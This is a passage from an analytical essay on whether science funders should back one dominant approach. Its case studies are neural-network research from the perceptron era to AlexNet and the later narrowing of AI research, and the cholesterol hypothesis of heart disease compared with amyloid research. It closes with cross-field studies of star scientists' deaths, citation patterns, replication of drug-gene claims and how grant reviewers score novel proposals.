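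Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people are bad at these tasks too, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That was a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision. He also objected that perceptron researchers had always seen the single-layer machine as a first step. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to deeper networks "is sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it.

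Their judgement was wrong. In the 1980s researchers began training networks with hidden layers by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how changing each weight would affect that error, so that all the weights can be adjusted at once. Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, contrasts this with the slow alternative of changing one weight slightly and checking whether the network does better.

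### What ended the first wave

Two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford couldn't train networks with several layers and applied its methods to antennas and signal filters, where they worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same difficulty. Its money ran out in 1966, and it went on to build Shakey, a mobile robot based on symbolic AI. The book is still popularly blamed for ending neural network research. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, when he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book had stopped them. His criticisms may have begun to hurt the field before he published them, because he had been making them at conferences since about 1960.

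US military funding was heavily concentrated on symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that his office could offer researchers about $40,000 or $50,000, while the defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA's AI money went mainly to symbolic work at places such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. According to Denicoff, Rosenblatt had failed to raise larger sums well before 1969. Charles Rosen, who helped lead the Stanford Research Institute group, said he needed up to two years to persuade ARPA to fund the robot Shakey, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background in them. The Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget then required military-funded research to have direct military relevance, and a Cornell colleague blamed it for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants.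 Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

More money may not have rescued the work. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the ONR, thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff said that researchers always say they needed just one more year and one more million dollars. Both men were defending their own office's decisions, but they had a point. Rosenblatt's last big project was Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, and building it on a larger scale would not have shown how to train its hidden layers. Money for a few mathematicians to work on training might have helped more. Backpropagation requires only calculus and units whose output changes smoothly, so someone could have found it years earlier.

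Olazaran is right that the theorems covered only single-layer networks and so could not justify rejecting the whole approach. He concludes that the rejection was a social outcome, but he starts from a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone can never settle a scientific dispute, so he was bound to find a social cause. His own interviews suggest that disappointing results came first. ARPA's preference for symbolic AI then made it hard to stay in the field, and the book gave people a respectable reason not to return.

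### Who kept the approach going

In the 1970s neural networks survived mostly outside AI, among people who studied the brain and psychology. They included Teuvo Kohonen and Christoph von der Malsburg in Europe, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States. The approach did relatively better in Europe. In his 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, James Lighthill gave computer models of the brain as much attention as symbolic AI. This diversity was unplanned and existed because countries and disciplines made funding decisions separately, so ARPA's low opinion of perceptrons didn't determine whether a neuroscientist in Japan got funded.

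Backpropagation made neural networks popular again in the 1980s, but they fell out of favor again in the 1990s, this time after the field had tested them fairly. Hinton attributes this second decline to other machine-learning methods working better on the modest-sized datasets of the time.

Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist, moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 and became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded largely by Canadian governments. In 2004 he and his colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which he led for ten years. Its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, as well as Andrew Ng, Max Welling, Sebastian Seung and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded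 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024).

The institute reportedly gave the programme about $10 million over those ten years. Around 15 people attended the meeting where the group made its pitch. Split equally among that many members, the money would have come to about $67,000 a year each, enough for a student or two but not for a laboratory. The members needed other grants too, and Hinton gives equal credit to NSERC, Canada's main science funding council. The programme mostly added a community. Its members met regularly, and in 2005 they held a week-long summer school for 28 students. Philip Kitcher's point about critical mass applies here, because the institute funded a whole group at once, so nobody had to take up the unpopular approach alone.

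Mel Silverman, who recommended the programme, was a physician. Most computer scientists at the time thought the group's ideas were crazy, and a panel of them would probably have turned it down. Silverman was trained in a different field, so he was less likely to make the same mistakes, but he also had little basis for judging the science. He was impressed partly by how respectfully everyone in the room listened to Hinton.

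### From speech to images

The first big success came in 2009, when Hinton's students trained a network to identify the basic sounds of speech in a recording. *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes the result as better than anything companies had achieved in three decades. Microsoft and IBM took on two of the students as interns. A third, Navdeep Jaitly, offered the method to BlackBerry's maker, which declined. He went to Google, which built the technology into its Android phones.

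In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network now known as AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. The network had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the best competing team. The students had trained it in about a week on two graphics chips made for video games. Most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

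### Whether the small grant mattered

Faster chips and bigger datasets explain the timing better than the grant does. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) summarises Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery" argument that an AI method can succeed only if suitable chips, software and data happen to exist. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not run them on a large scale until the 2010s. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* adds that other techniques might have prevailed without graphics chips. Even an article on the Canadian institute's own website, Bawagan's *A recipe for Canada's AI Revolution* (2017), says that deep learning would have been impossible without massive datasets and computing power.

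But any AI laboratory could have bought those graphics chips. To use them as the Toronto team did, a laboratory also needed people who knew how to train deep networks, and by 2004 few places still taught this. The programme helped keep such people in the field and train more of them. Without it, another group would probably have produced a similar result before long. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, outside the Canadian programme, had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with deep networks trained on graphics chips. The grant may therefore have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years, and it was probably part of the reason the breakthrough happened in Toronto.

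That would still be an excellent return on $10 million, though people remember this programme because it succeeded. A fair estimate of what such grants achieve would also count the other unpopular ideas the institute funded, which are left out of its accounts of Hinton's career. Exploration was a public good, as in Jingyi Wu's models, and Canada didn't keep much of the benefit. Salakhutdinov told Hemmadi that the people driving the technology were all in the United States.

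Neural networks, unlike the bacterial explanation of ulcers, really were the weaker option in the 1990s, and became the stronger one when other technologies improved. A fair test at the time would have led to the wrong long-term conclusion. Funders therefore have a reason to keep a small group working on a losing approach if something specific is holding it back and that is likely to change, though many losing approaches don't meet this condition. For neural networks, one obstacle was a lack of computing power, which had been getting cheaper for decades.

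### How the winner narrowed the field

By 2020 the main worry had reversed, and critics feared that deep learning was crowding out everything else. Klinger and colleagues tested this with 1.84 million papers posted online before peer review, about 100,000 of them on AI. A program grouped words that often appear together in abstracts into topics, and the team kept 557 of these. The team then measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, partly with the same sum of squared shares that gives the effective number. Other measures accounted for how different the topics were from one another.

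On the measures that consider the size of each topic, diversity rose strongly after 2012, so the first years of deep learning's success made AI research more varied. By the same measures, diversity stopped rising in about 2017, and some of the team's further checks showed a decline. The stagnation is surprising because 60 per cent of all the field's papers appeared after 2018, and one would expect so many new papers to bring in new subjects.

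Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other research on every measure, even in samples of equal size. Companies did more work on online advertising, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and less on health and ethics. The evidence was weaker when the team compared individual organisations and allowed for how much each published, as only five of 18 tests showed a gap unlikely to arise by chance. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also appeared unusually narrow, so companies are probably not the whole explanation.

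The diversity of topics is an imperfect measure of the diversity of approaches. A paper on medical scans and a paper on translation count as different topics even if both use the same kind of network, so AI research could look varied while nearly everyone relied on one method. The data also end in August 2020, before most of the growth in large language models.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and calculated how unevenly the field's attention was spread among such words each year. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every word gets equal attention and close to 1 if a single word gets nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year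 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI grew from 40 per cent of computer-science papers to more than 55 per cent.

Many established researchers moved into AI too. The team counted 918,862 changes in authors' main subject between AI, computer systems and theory. Of these, 54 per cent were moves into AI, so moves into the field outnumbered moves out of it.

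The paper's boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the ideas from which the next one might come. The team counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers two years in a row, and stopped counting it after three years below that level. The number of ideas rose to a new high after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, but fell back each time, more steeply the second time.

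The evidence for narrowing is stronger than the evidence for exhaustion. Growth alone doesn't explain the rise in the Gini coefficient, because the field also grew before 2017, when the coefficient hardly moved. Researchers' use of language models to write abstracts may have made their vocabulary more alike, but only in the last few years of the data. However, counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas. A noun may disappear because researchers have settled on a different name for the same thing, and very recent ideas have had little time to qualify. Lu and colleagues accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about language models.

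### The case for concentration

Deep learning beat rival methods at speech recognition in 2009 and at image recognition in 2012, before it dominated the field and attracted large investments. The convergence on it was therefore mostly ordinary agreement, not premature convergence. Concentration has also had benefits. Large language models were developed in the years when attention narrowed most, and Lu and colleagues themselves count them as one of the field's three major breakthroughs since 2012. Critics quoted in the 2020 study thought that deep learning's weaknesses, such as its poor performance in unfamiliar situations, might call for other methods. Since then, AI systems have improved enormously, mainly through more work on neural networks.

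The OECD essay concedes that concentration might be saving researchers from dead ends, and that nobody has measured the harm from lost diversity. Lu and colleagues answer that a field can pursue its best approach intensively and still preserve the variety that a successor would need. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly supports their argument. It combined deep neural networks with tree search, a much older AI technique for looking ahead through possible moves.

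The Canadian programme cost about $1 million a year, so a funder could support 20 similar groups for $20 million a year and accept that most would fail. That would probably not be enough today. Hinton's students needed two graphics chips to show that their approach worked, but a serious rival to today's language models might need a large data centre for a fair test. The OECD essay recommends that governments give universities better computing facilities and fund research on methods other than deep learning.

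## Cholesterol and heart disease: a concentrated bet that was right

The cholesterol explanation of heart disease turned out to be right, even though heart research in 1982 looked much as Alzheimer's research did 30 years later. It had a favoured molecule, strong evidence from a rare inherited disease, expensive public trials and drugs that had done little for patients.

Cells need cholesterol, a fatty substance that doesn't dissolve in blood. The body carries most of it in particles called low-density lipoprotein (LDL). The lipid hypothesis is that too much LDL in the blood causes atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the artery walls. If a deposit bursts in an artery that supplies the heart, the resulting clot can cause a heart attack. The diet-heart hypothesis is the further claim that eating saturated fat causes heart disease by raising cholesterol. Someone can accept that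 LDL causes heart disease and still doubt that changing people's diets prevents much of it.

### Early evidence from rabbits and families

In 1913 Nikolai Anitschkow, a young pathologist in St Petersburg, fed rabbits pure cholesterol dissolved in sunflower oil. Their arteries developed deposits much like those in human patients, while rabbits that ate only the oil stayed healthy. *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy* (Steinberg, 2004) describes how other laboratories tried the experiment on rats and dogs and saw no deposits. These animals convert cholesterol into bile acids so efficiently that their blood cholesterol hardly rises, so the experiments hadn't tested whether high blood cholesterol causes deposits. But most doctors thought atherosclerosis was an inevitable part of ageing, and they dismissed Anitschkow's result as a peculiarity of rabbits.

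Cholesterol was therefore itself a neglected explanation for about 30 years. Human evidence then accumulated, as *The "Mevalonate hypothesis"* recounts. In 1939 Müller described families with inherited high cholesterol and far more heart disease than other people. In 1950 John Gofman showed that most of their cholesterol was in LDL and similar particles, and that levels of these particles correlated with heart disease. In the 1970s Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein traced the families' high cholesterol to a faulty receptor that fails to remove LDL from the blood. People who inherit two faulty copies of the receptor gene can have heart attacks in childhood. These families provided genetic evidence for the role of cholesterol in heart disease, as the Jennings family later did for amyloid in Alzheimer's.

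### Two decades of unconvincing trials

The American Heart Association advised people at high risk to change their diets in 1961, and extended the advice to the general public in 1964. When it issued the 1961 advice, no randomised trial had tested whether changing the type of fat people ate helped those who had already had a heart attack, according to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*.

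Both sides could cite evidence from the trials that followed. Some small diet trials suggested a benefit. In a large European trial published in 1978, the drug clofibrate lowered cholesterol and prevented some heart attacks, but more men died on the drug than in the comparison group. Ivan Frantz tested a diet low in saturated fat on more than 9,000 people in Minnesota institutions. The diet lowered their cholesterol but not their death rate. The trial ended in 1973, but Frantz's team did not publish its main results until 1989.

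The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, funded two long and expensive trials in 1972 and 1973. One of them, the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, enrolled 12,866 men at high risk because of smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Half received advice on diet and smoking and treatment for high blood pressure, and the other half went back to their own doctors. After about seven years, 17.9 of every 1,000 men in the treated group had died of coronary heart disease, compared with 19.3 in the other group. That difference could easily have arisen by chance. Deaths from all causes were slightly higher in the treated group.

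The trial barely tested the lipid hypothesis, though its result, published in 1982, looked like strong evidence against it. Many men in the comparison group also changed their habits, and the two groups' cholesterol levels ended up only about 2 per cent apart.

The Coronary Primary Prevention Trial was a better test because its two groups differed only in the drug they were given. Staff screened 480,000 men to find 3,806 with very high cholesterol and no sign of heart disease, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial* (2010). Half took cholestyramine, a resin that traps bile acids in the gut, so the liver takes LDL from the blood to make more bile acids. The rest took a placebo, and all the men followed a moderate cholesterol-lowering diet. *The Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial results* (1984) reports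 that LDL fell by 20.3 per cent on the drug, 12.6 percentage points more than on placebo.

Over an average of 7.4 years, 155 men on cholestyramine had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 187 on placebo. That is a 19 per cent reduction, but doctors had to treat 59 men for seven years to prevent one heart attack or coronary death. Total deaths were almost equal, at 68 and 71. The researchers used a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test gives about a 6.5 per cent chance of a gap at least this large if the drug did nothing, just above the usual 5 per cent limit. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics* is right that "19 per cent" made the drug sound more useful than it was. As evidence about the cause of heart disease, though, the result fitted what researchers already knew from animals and families.

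### The drugs and genes that settled it

The decisive drugs, statins, came from outside the American grant system. Akira Endo worked for the Japanese company Sankyo and learned about the dangers of cholesterol during a two-year stay in New York, as American Scientist's *Statins* recounts. He knew that fungi make chemicals that kill bacteria, and guessed that some might also make chemicals that block cholesterol production. In the early 1970s he found one, compactin, the first statin. Two studies in 1980 and 1981, with 11 and 7 patients who had inherited high cholesterol, showed that it lowered their cholesterol by about a third.

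The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, gave a statin or a placebo to 4,444 people who already had heart disease. After 5.4 years, 8 per cent of the statin group and 12 per cent of the placebo group had died, according to Naked Capitalism's *What if Medicine Were Taught Like a Science, Part 2* (2022). The statin prevented about one death for every 30 people who took it. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 3,000 trials. According to *In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial*, the result ended fears that lowering cholesterol would cause as many deaths as it prevented. In a later trial of people without heart disease, described in *Management of Dyslipidemia in Adults*, another statin reduced LDL by 26 per cent and coronary disease by 31 per cent.

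Genetics then provided a test that didn't depend on any drug. The protein PCSK9 destroys the receptors that remove LDL from the blood, so people with a weakened version of it have low LDL from birth. Because they inherit the variant by chance, comparing them with other people is a little like a lifelong randomised trial. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported on Americans followed for 15 years from middle age. Black participants with one of two such variants had 28 per cent lower LDL and 88 per cent less coronary disease than those without. The 88 per cent figure is imprecise, because only one of the 85 carriers developed the disease. White participants with a milder variant had 15 per cent lower LDL and 47 per cent less coronary disease.

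| What lowered LDL | Reduction in LDL | Reduction in coronary disease | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholestyramine | 13% | 19% | 7.4 years |
| Pravastatin | 26% | 31% | About 5 years |
| Simvastatin | 35% | 34% | 5.4 years |
| Mild PCSK9 variant | 15% | 47% | Lifelong |
| Stronger PCSK9 variants | 28% | 88% | Lifelong |

Among the drugs, larger reductions in LDL prevented more disease. The genetic variants prevented much more disease than drugs that lowered LDL by a similar amount, probably because deposits build up over decades. A correct hypothesis can therefore look doubtful if treatments are weak or start late.

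### How concentrated money and opinion were

The two big American trials depended on one institute and together reportedly cost about $250 million. According to CDEK, a drug-trial database, the cholestyramine trial ran in twelve clinics belonging to a single programme of that institute. Funding for large trials was therefore concentrated, but this doesn't show what share of all heart research concerned cholesterol. The institute also funded research into other explanations, including smoking and blood pressure. It spent much of the trial money on a test that the cholesterol hypothesis could have failed. Its own account of the cholestyramine trial, *Lipids Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial (LRC-CPPT)*, acknowledges that when enrolment began in 1973 there was only limited evidence that lowering cholesterol helped.

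Opinion was much less concentrated than funding. In 1969 Frantz and a colleague wrote that some respected scientists thought the case was proven and further trials were unethical, while others thought the evidence too slight to justify more work. A 1976 editorial in the *British Heart Journal* called the idea that raised cholesterol causes heart disease "untenable". The sceptics included John McMichael, Britain's leading cardiologist, and Edward Ahrens, who had himself shown that diet could lower cholesterol. Steinberg writes in *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part IV* (2006) that most clinicians were still unpersuaded in the early 1980s. He suggests in part III (2005) that one reason was probably the lack of a detailed account of how cholesterol damages an artery.

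Critics' complaints about exclusion centre on a conference the NIH held in December 1984 to decide what doctors should do about cholesterol. Markle and Chubin write in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine* that NIH staff compared these conferences to a court, in which a panel hears evidence from speakers and the audience. The panel unanimously endorsed lowering it. Michael Oliver, a prominent British sceptic, said the organisers had chosen members who would predictably reach that verdict. Jacoby, Rose and Steinberg replied in *Consensus conference on cholesterol and heart disease* (1985) that the panel had reviewed the evidence and that the process didn't inhibit disagreement.

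Oliver had a point, because the panel was more certain than a single trial with a borderline result in middle-aged men warranted, and recommending treatment for high-risk patients was easier to justify than advising the whole population. The panel did not silence its critics. Science News' *Cholesterol Confab* (1984) had the subtitle "Advise and Dissent", Ahrens asked in *The Lancet* the following year whether the question was settled, and *The Atlantic* put an attack on the "cholesterol myth" on its cover in 1989.

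Some dissenters may still have lost funding. George Mann, a biochemist at Vanderbilt University who accused the trial's directors of manipulating their data, reportedly said he had lost an NIH grant because of his opposition. In the 1960s the sugar industry also paid Harvard researchers to write reviews that blamed fat and played down sugar. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a review sceptical of the cholesterol hypothesis, concedes that some historians think the industry merely exploited a view that scientists already held. A larger role for sugar would weaken the diet-heart hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that LDL is harmless.

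Steinberg is not a neutral historian. He chaired the 1984 panel, and the *Atlantic* article named him as one of five researchers who had offered to answer questions about Merck's new statin. He thinks exaggerated scepticism delayed treatment for years, which is plausible for patients with very high cholesterol. His account of how freely the sceptics wrote is reliable because their articles are on record. The evidence that researchers shut out dissenters is weaker for cholesterol than for amyloid.

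### What a failed trial can show

The more likely a trial was to succeed if a hypothesis were true, the more its failure counts against the hypothesis. Suppose an observer gives a hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being right. A weak drug might have a 30 per cent chance of success if the hypothesis is right and a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work if it is wrong. If the trial fails, the observer should lower the probability that the hypothesis is right to about 42 per cent. A powerful drug might have a 90 per cent chance of success if the hypothesis is right, so its failure should lower the probability from 50 to about 9 per cent. Three independent failures of the weak drug would lower the probability only to about 27 per cent.

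Defenders of amyloid draw on the cholesterol precedent. CrossFit's *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's cabal thwarted progress* reports that after one antibody failed in 2016, the Columbia neurologist Lawrence Honig said amyloid was still a valid target but researchers had not managed to "engage it adequately". CenterWatch's *Researchers look to disease-modifying therapy to ward off, possibly prevent Alzheimer's disease* describes a proposal to use amyloid drugs as doctors use statins, before symptoms appear. Strobel's *Prevention With Statins* makes the most detailed comparison. Most people with high cholesterol don't have the inherited disease, yet the drugs that helped affected families also helped the others, because both groups had too much cholesterol in their blood. Strobel accepts that researchers don't yet know whether inherited and common Alzheimer's share a pathway in the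 same way.

The comparison works well for the early antibodies, which removed little amyloid, like the weak cholesterol treatments, but less well for the later ones. Simvastatin lowered LDL by about a third and cut deaths by 30 per cent in people who were already ill. The newer antibodies clear most of the plaques but slow decline by less than a third.

Part of this gap may come from the organs involved. Preventing a second heart attack helps a patient whose heart still works, but removing amyloid plaques can't restore dead nerve cells. Trial length matters too. In a 2017 trial, a drug that blocks PCSK9 lowered LDL by 59 per cent but reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by only 15 per cent over about two years. The main amyloid antibody trials lasted about 18 months, so they may also understate the effect of many years of treatment.

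Drugs that reduce amyloid production are a harder problem for the comparison, because they are the closest equivalent of statins. BACE inhibitors block an enzyme that helps cut amyloid-beta from its parent protein. Merck's verubecestat lowered amyloid-beta in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent, but it didn't slow their decline, and in a trial of people with very early symptoms the higher dose made them worse. *Pathological depositions in human disease* attributes the failure of these drugs to side effects of blocking the enzyme and, probably, to treatment that came too late. That may be correct, because cholesterol researchers had a similar failure. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of torcetrapib, which lowered LDL by about 25 per cent, because more patients were dying on it than in the comparison group. Researchers largely blamed effects of the drug unrelated to LDL. But statin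 trials had already shown that lowering LDL saves lives, whereas no drug that reduces amyloid production has yet slowed Alzheimer's in a large trial.

Amyloid has a rough equivalent of the PCSK9 evidence. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a rare variant of the APP gene that reduces amyloid production. The variant was about five times as common in very old people without Alzheimer's as in patients, which is good evidence that the gene's products matter. But it also reduces the longer fragment that Rachael Neve and Ralph Nixon suspect, so it can't show which product causes the harm.

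The cholesterol precedent gives funders a good reason to finish testing amyloid drugs in people who don't yet have symptoms, but not to deny money to research on other explanations in the meantime. Heart researchers concentrated on cholesterol, but they also studied smoking and blood pressure, and they tried lowering cholesterol with diets, resins and several kinds of drug before statins worked.

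### The problem of choosing only failures

Studying only failed fields can make concentration look harmful when it isn't. Suppose 80 of 100 fields concentrate on one approach, the other 20 spread their money, and half of each group fails. Of the 50 failures, 40, or 80 per cent, were concentrated. But 80 per cent of the successes were concentrated too, so concentration made no difference to the failure rate.

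Complaints from dissenters are evidence about how a field treats them, but they don't show whether the dominant view is wrong. Hindsight makes it easier to confuse the two. The 1989 *Atlantic* article compared the supporters of cholesterol treatment to "a medical version of the military-industrial complex", much like the "cabal" that Alzheimer's researchers described to Sharon Begley 30 years later. If statins had failed, people would probably now quote Mann as someone who saw the error early.

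The cholesterol case is also hand-picked, since it is famous for succeeding. It shows that a concentrated bet can succeed, but not how often. To estimate how often, researchers would have to choose fields without regard to how they turned out, group them by how concentrated they were at some earlier date, and count the successes in each group.

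## What studies of many fields find about concentration and diversity

Researchers who compare hundreds or thousands of fields don't have to choose cases by their outcomes, but they can't examine each field closely enough to judge whether it backed the right approach. Most of these studies instead count papers, citations and grants. Those counts can mislead, since a much-cited paper may be wrong and a field may publish on many topics while relying on one method. Only one of the studies discussed here, on drugs and genes, compares what scientists published with an independent experiment.

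### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim. Among 12,935 elite life scientists, it identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61.

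The team built subfields around the papers each star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each of these papers, an algorithm found the papers most similar to it in keywords, title and abstract, and that set counted as one subfield. The median subfield had 58 papers by the time the star died. The team compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 built the same way around scientists who were still alive, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the death. A death seldom has anything to do with the state of the science, so this comparison is better evidence of cause than most research on the subject.

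After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so for every 100 papers a subfield would otherwise have produced, it lost about two from co-authors and gained about eight from others. The estimated overall increase of about 5 per cent was too imprecise to rule out no change. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

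Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had worked in other subfields, and few came from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on recent ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 38 per cent among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers, but didn't rise among the least-cited quarter. The new papers seldom displaced the older work, so there is little sign that the deaths led subfields to abandon mistaken ideas.

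The stars had hardly any formal power to keep outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist deterred outsiders. Their view is supported by the finding that outsiders' papers rose by 13 per cent after the more-cited half of the stars died, but by only 4 per cent after the rest did. If they are right, even a fair review panel will receive few applications from outsiders. The results fit Planck's picture of an old guard less well, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young.

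The study can't show whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable that other work would have been. For this reason, Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions. They add that a dominant leader may help a young field by holding it to shared assumptions and methods.

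### Large fields and their most-cited papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that fields publishing more papers replace their leading ideas more slowly. The study covered 90 million papers from 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers and compared the ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and a correlation of 0 that one year's order did not help predict the next year's. The correlation was 0.25 for subjects publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those publishing 100,000.

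Citations also became more unequal as subjects grew. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the citations and the less-cited half received 44 per cent. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent and the less-cited half received just over 20 per cent.

Papers that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 per cent also got there faster in larger fields, typically taking nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans infer that ideas in small fields spread gradually, as readers follow up references, whereas a paper in a huge field either becomes well known immediately or never does.

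They suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors present their ideas as extensions of famous ones. New ideas also compete for attention, and when too many arrive together, none holds it long enough to spread. Funding is involved only indirectly, because more money usually means more papers.

The main difficulty is that large fields also tend to be old. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, describe an alternative explanation in which a young field explores until it finds fruitful ideas, then grows because those ideas work. A stable list of famous papers would then be a sign of ordinary agreement. The effect of size remained when they allowed for the passage of time, but they accept that they can't rule this explanation out.

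Chance may also explain part of the result. In a small subject, the fiftieth most-cited paper may receive only a handful of citations a year, so a few more or fewer can change the ranking. A field can also change its approach while its most-cited papers stay the same. For example, a paper that introduced a standard laboratory technique can stay at the top for decades while scientists use the technique to test rival theories.

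### Agreement that does not replicate

The best evidence on correlated errors comes from Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a specific human gene, and compared each with the results of an automated experiment that had treated cells with thousands of compounds and measured how their genes responded. A claim counted as replicated if the experiment found an effect in the same direction. The published claims replicated 56 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

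The team then examined 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a clear result from the robots. They called a community centralised if a few authors had written most of the papers about a claim. The odds of replication for claims from centralised communities were 0.36 times those for claims from decentralised ones. For example, if a claim from a decentralised community had a 70 per cent chance of replicating, a similar claim from a centralised community would have a chance of about 46 per cent.

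According to the team's model, a claim with many supporting papers from one centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Two papers on the same claim reached the same conclusion 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author, compared with 88.9 per cent if they came from separate teams.

*Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, offers another explanation. Outside laboratories may prefer to study results that look likely to hold up under different conditions. Claims that attract many independent teams would then replicate better even if the teams' independence had no effect. Evans replied that outside laboratories can't know in advance which claims are right, and that it is more likely that laboratories hold back results that contradict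 their own earlier papers. His reply is only partly convincing, because scientists often hear about failed experiments from colleagues long before anyone publishes them. Danchev accepted that the findings show an association, not a cause.

It is also unclear which kind of independence matters. Claims replicated more often when the supporting papers had different authors, used different methods or cited different earlier work, but these features usually occur together, and the team couldn't fully separate their effects. The study covers only one simple type of claim. A robot can check whether a drug makes a gene more active, but not whether amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease.

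### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Avin's figures on novelty, in which proposals did best when about half their key terms were new, come from an experiment at an American medical school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped the school run a real grant competition for research on endocrine diseases, which they describe in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it, so reputation and friendship should have had little influence.

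Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest and most distant reviewers differed by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and because reviewers were assigned at random, closeness very likely caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more faults. Gallo and colleagues similarly found that self-described experts score more harshly. If this holds elsewhere, a dominant approach gets no advantage from having its supporters review one another's proposals, and may even suffer from it.

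Highly novel proposals lost about as much, but the evidence here is weaker because the team could randomly assign reviewers, not novelty. Very novel proposals may have been of lower quality, and Boudreau and colleagues say they can't exclude this.

Other studies find a similar pattern but don't resolve that doubt. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of panels that select research and development projects, argues that some novelty increases the share of the requested money a project receives, but too much reduces it. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of the European Research Council, a large public funder. Applicants with a history of high-risk research did worse, mainly in the first round, when panel members saw only a short project description and a CV.

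Novelty is also an imperfect measure of whether few researchers pursue an approach. A proposal to work on neural networks in 1995 would have contained few new terms, because the approach was already decades old. Reviewers disliked neural networks for other reasons, and an experiment on novelty can't show how often that happens. Rejection can end a line of research. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down.

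### Bigger grants and longer ones

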